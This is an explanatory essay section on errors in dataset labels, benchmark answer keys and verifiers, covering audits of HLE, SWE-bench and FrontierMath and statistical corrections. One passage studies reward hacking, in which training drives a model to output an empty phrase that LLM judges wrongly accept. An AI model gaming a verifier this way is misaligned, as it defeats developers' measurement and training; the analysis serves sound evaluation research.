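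A simple random sample is a poor way to check a rare category. If 1% of 50,000 scans have the label "tumour", a sample of 200 will contain about two of them. The team could instead audit 100 scans labelled "tumour" and 100 labelled "healthy". If 20 of the first group and 1 of the second are wrong, the dataset has about 100 wrong labels among its 500 "tumour" scans and 495 among its 49,500 "healthy" ones. The overall error rate is 1.2%, although 21 errors in 200 might suggest 10.5%. (The estimate for the healthy scans is very uncertain, since it depends on a single error.)

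Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that practitioners regularly notice wrong labels in public datasets but generally don't document or publish these errors. The next team has to find them again.

How much a 6% error rate matters depends on what the labels are for. Suppose the company uses its questions to test models, and a model's wrong answers never match a wrong reference answer.

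| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of recorded failures in which the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 6% |
| 90% | 85% | 35% |
| 98% | 92% | 75% |

Errors in a test's answer key are a minor problem when measuring a weak model, but they account for most of a very good model's recorded failures. A test can therefore become misleading as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

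### Errors in well-known tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that didn't fit a trained model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, or only a sample in the two largest collections, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

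Northcutt and colleagues call their 3.3% error estimate a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the algorithm didn't flag. But they also counted a label as wrong when the workers couldn't agree on any answer. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they counted 2,916 of the 50,000 labels as wrong, but the workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative for only 1,428 of them, and some of the other photographs had two right labels or none.

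Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But the larger models had learned to reproduce some of the systematic errors, and did worse than smaller ones on the mislabelled images when scored against the corrected labels. A dataset with more such errors could lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

More recent tests are much harder and seem to have higher error rates. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the leading models of the time. Keeping only questions that models fail increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The organisers then keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. Selection alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 34%.

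FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported 50%, and left the other 20% open to interpretation. The exam's creators then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. None of these figures applies to the whole exam, because most of its questions are about other subjects.

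Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Outside experts, several AI models and the company's own reviewers accepted 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The revised and unsettled questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and "unsettled" often meant that the team lacked a dependable way to check. Among the questions that failed the first round, 37% of the maths answers were invalid, and the reviewers could not decide about roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities.

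The corrections raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 percentage points. On questions where the revision changed the problem or the answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same, but some gaps narrowed. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. Part of the rise may come from the method, since models helped find the faulty answers and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but an error that all the models shared would have been less likely to be noticed.

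### What a selected sample can't show

Two audits of coding tests show how much it matters which items are checked carefully. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Three experts had vetted each problem, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws survived. OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. After auditing that test too, OpenAI withdrew its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

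| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems that got a close review | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers per problem | At least six engineers | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers |
| Problems judged flawed | At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
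| Flawed problems as a share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

A typical flawed test in SWE-bench Verified loaded a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description didn't mention that name, so a program that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.

The auditors looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are a common reason for failure, so the 59.4% can't be the error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the set would be flawed. The true share could be higher, particularly because the audit was unlikely to reveal tests that are too lenient. Models can pass those tests with incomplete work, which keeps the problems off a list of failures.

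OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro checked for lenient tests. Engineers chose them as the main flaw in 9.4% of problems, and a researcher working with agents did so in 4.1%. Both percentages are out of all 731 problems, including 445 that never got a close review. The true rates would be higher if the filter missed flaws and lower if the reviewers raised false alarms. OpenAI could have estimated both kinds of error by mixing a random sample of unflagged problems into the reviewers' work.

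Errors in a test can raise scores as well as lower them, because a model can still pass some "broken" problems. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 problems. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement, or seen the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the software.

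Selecting items at random for a second check isn't enough if that check is too weak to find the errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

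According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. The collection had grown since 2024, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the 5% that second reviewers found that year. But if the early problems were as faulty as the later ones, those reviewers had caught only about one error in eight. A confidence interval around the 5% would not have revealed the missed errors, because it accounts only for chance in which problems were sampled.

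### Training on a verifier that makes mistakes

In RLVR, a verifier's mistakes also affect what a model learns. Let *p* be the share of a model's responses that are correct. Sensitivity is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is

expected reward = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

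The first part comes from correct responses and the second from wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Rearranging gives

expected reward = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*

If a verifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, where *p* is the fraction of responses that are correct. When a model improves from 50% to 60% correct, its expected reward rises from 0.55 to 0.62. With a perfect verifier it would rise by 0.10, so the errors reduce the increase by 30%, and the developer needs about twice as many responses to detect the same improvement. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the expected reward no longer depends on *p*, and if they add up to less, wrong responses get higher rewards on average than right ones.

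*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same boundary from a mathematical model of RLVR. In its experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, models learned as long as the verifier was on the right side of the boundary, and noise mainly slowed them down.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, and its score on the test MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A verifier that flips a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, so random rewards should have taught the model nothing. Spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a useful habit the Qwen model already had of reasoning in the form of computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that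 Qwen models had already seen much of the test. In its experiments on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

The formula describes the average reward, not every side effect of training, so these results don't refute it. But they show that a rising score is poor evidence that a verifier works. To test the verifier, a developer can train a second copy of the model on random rewards and see how much of the gain remains.

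### When a model finds the verifier's mistakes

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed. That is reasonable if the verifier's mistakes are random, because a model can't learn to cause a random mistake. But many mistakes are predictable, and training favours any response that reliably produces one.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models comparing responses with a reference answer often accepted a response that was just a colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

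Suppose 30% of a model's genuine attempts are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts a certain empty phrase. A genuine attempt gets an average reward of 0.305, while the phrase gets 1. The table shows what happens as training makes the phrase more common.

| Share of responses that are the empty phrase | Correct responses | Average reward | Specificity |
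|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.31 | 94% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.65 | 39% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

An audit before training would have found an excellent verifier, with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Halfway through training, these rates still add up to more than 100%, but training is making the model worse. As with human judges, the developer therefore has to measure the error rates again during training and check the responses the verifier accepts especially closely.

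### Correcting many cheap labels with a few careful ones

The formula for the noisy verifier also works in reverse. Someone who knows a labeller's error rates can work out how common a problem really is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The annotator in the first worked case flagged 90% of medical answers with an error and 20% of those without. If she flags 27% of a large set, the true rate of answers with an error is (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. This prevalence correction is sensitive to mistakes in her error rates. If she actually flagged 22% of answers without an error instead of 20%, the result would be 7%.

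Auditors make mistakes too, so the correction also applies to an audit. Suppose the auditors who marked 12 of 200 answers wrong catch 90% of wrong answers but also reject 2% of right ones. The true error rate would be about 4.5%, not 6%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate error rates. It combines a cheap label for every item with gold labels for a random sample:

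estimate = average cheap label on all items + average of (gold label − cheap label) in the sample

Suppose a language model checks 50,000 medical answers and flags 10.8% of them as wrong. Experts then check a random sample of 500 and find errors in 52, or 10.4%. The model had flagged 55 answers in that sample, or 11.0%, including 46 of the 52 with errors and 9 that were correct. It therefore overstated the error rate in the sample by 0.6 points. Subtracting that from 10.8% gives an estimate of 10.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either way. The experts' labels alone would have given 10.4%, plus or minus 2.7 points. Getting the smaller interval from experts alone would take about 1,500 expert labels, so using the model's labels saves about 1,000.

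The saving depends on how well the cheap labels track the gold ones. With the annotator who flags 20% of sound answers, the same calculation would give an interval of about 3.5 points either way, which is wider than if her labels were ignored. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving poor labels less weight. Every version needs a random gold sample and correct gold labels. The correction applies only to the estimate, so the 50,000 individual labels still contain the model's mistakes, and a developer who trains on them will train on those mistakes.

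### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, compares a model with each human annotator in turn. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have labelled the same 100 items. The test leaves out Ana and checks, for each item, whether she or the model agrees better with Ben and Cleo. A tie counts for both. If the model matches or beats Ana on 85 items and she matches or beats the model on 88, the model is slightly behind.

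Because human labels cost more, the team chooses a margin in advance, such as 15 percentage points, and subtracts it from each annotator's score. The model beats Ana if its 85% is significantly higher than her 88% minus 15 points, or 73%. The team repeats this for Ben and Cleo, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

This is a fairer test than requiring a model to match the majority almost perfectly, which few people would manage. But the standard is still the annotators' shared judgement, so a model will pass if it shares their mistakes and may fail if it avoids them. A team with a factual target should therefore also run the comparison against gold labels.

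A model can also pass such a test and still lead researchers to a false conclusion. Suppose two groups of users each write 10,000 posts, and 10% of each group's posts are hateful. A model labels every post correctly except for 1,000 harmless posts from the second group, which it flags as hateful. It's right about 95% of all posts, yet it makes the second group look twice as hateful as the first. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes a proof by Ludwig and colleagues that researchers' estimates can be badly wrong even when the average error is small, if the model's errors are related to what the researchers are studying.

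The choice of model or prompt can decide the result. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation*, a preliminary draft, changing the wording, the context or the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices matter by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and testing 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half.

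A conclusion counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the human labels supported, and those labels have errors too. Still, a researcher who tries several models could find one that supports almost any preferred result, without meaning to cheat. Choosing the model and prompt before looking at the results removes the temptation to pick a model for its result, but labeling errors remain, so the researcher still needs a random sample of careful human labels.

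### Gold labels are labels too

Every method in this section compares some labels with better ones, which someone also had to produce. Harvey and colleagues describe gold labels as stand-ins for the truth. Auditors can check the gold labels, but their verdicts are also labels that could be checked, and so on without end.

A corrected answer in *HLE-Verified* shows that this worry arises in practice. The question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word, and it was about how often words should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The recorded answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, because in theory the two sets of probabilities are identical. The revision is sensible if the question is about theory, but an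 engineer who ran the check might well get the original answer. The experts had to decide what the question meant, and other experts could decide differently.

The regress is less damaging than it seems, for two reasons. First, people can often recognise an error without knowing the right answer. In Harvey and colleagues' example, anyone can see that a photograph of a tree doesn't show a strawberry, even if they can't name the tree. Second, each check doesn't have to be better than the one before it, as long as it makes different mistakes.

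In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used this idea to check numbers in papers written by AI agents. Checking only whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that belonged to a different experiment. Their program also examines the words around the number, and they fixed its rules before anyone labelled a claim. Annotators who didn't know its verdicts agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, or 92% (interval 84% to 97%).

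The program certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the others were sound, so labelling them all false would have been wrong in most cases. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A team could therefore trust the program's approvals, use the model to sort the remaining claims, and have people check the doubtful ones.

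Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers. This judge passed twice as many as the benchmark's official judge, but ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order. The noisy-verifier formula predicts this pattern if the judges differ in strictness and each treats all the agents' papers alike. But with only 30 papers, the matching order could be luck. Anyone who relies on the pass rate itself also needs to know which judge is closer to the truth, which can't be determined from their verdicts alone.

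A team can also use two different methods to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose experts find 60 wrong answers in a dataset, a computer search finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The search found 40 of the experts' 60, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the errors, there are 75 in total, since 50 is two thirds of 75. The two lists together contain 70 different errors, so both methods missed about 5.

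Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish there are, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the two methods miss errors independently. If both miss the same subtle mistakes, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. A second panel of similar experts is therefore a poor second method. The team could instead check a numerical answer by direct computation, or a radiologist's reading by biopsy.
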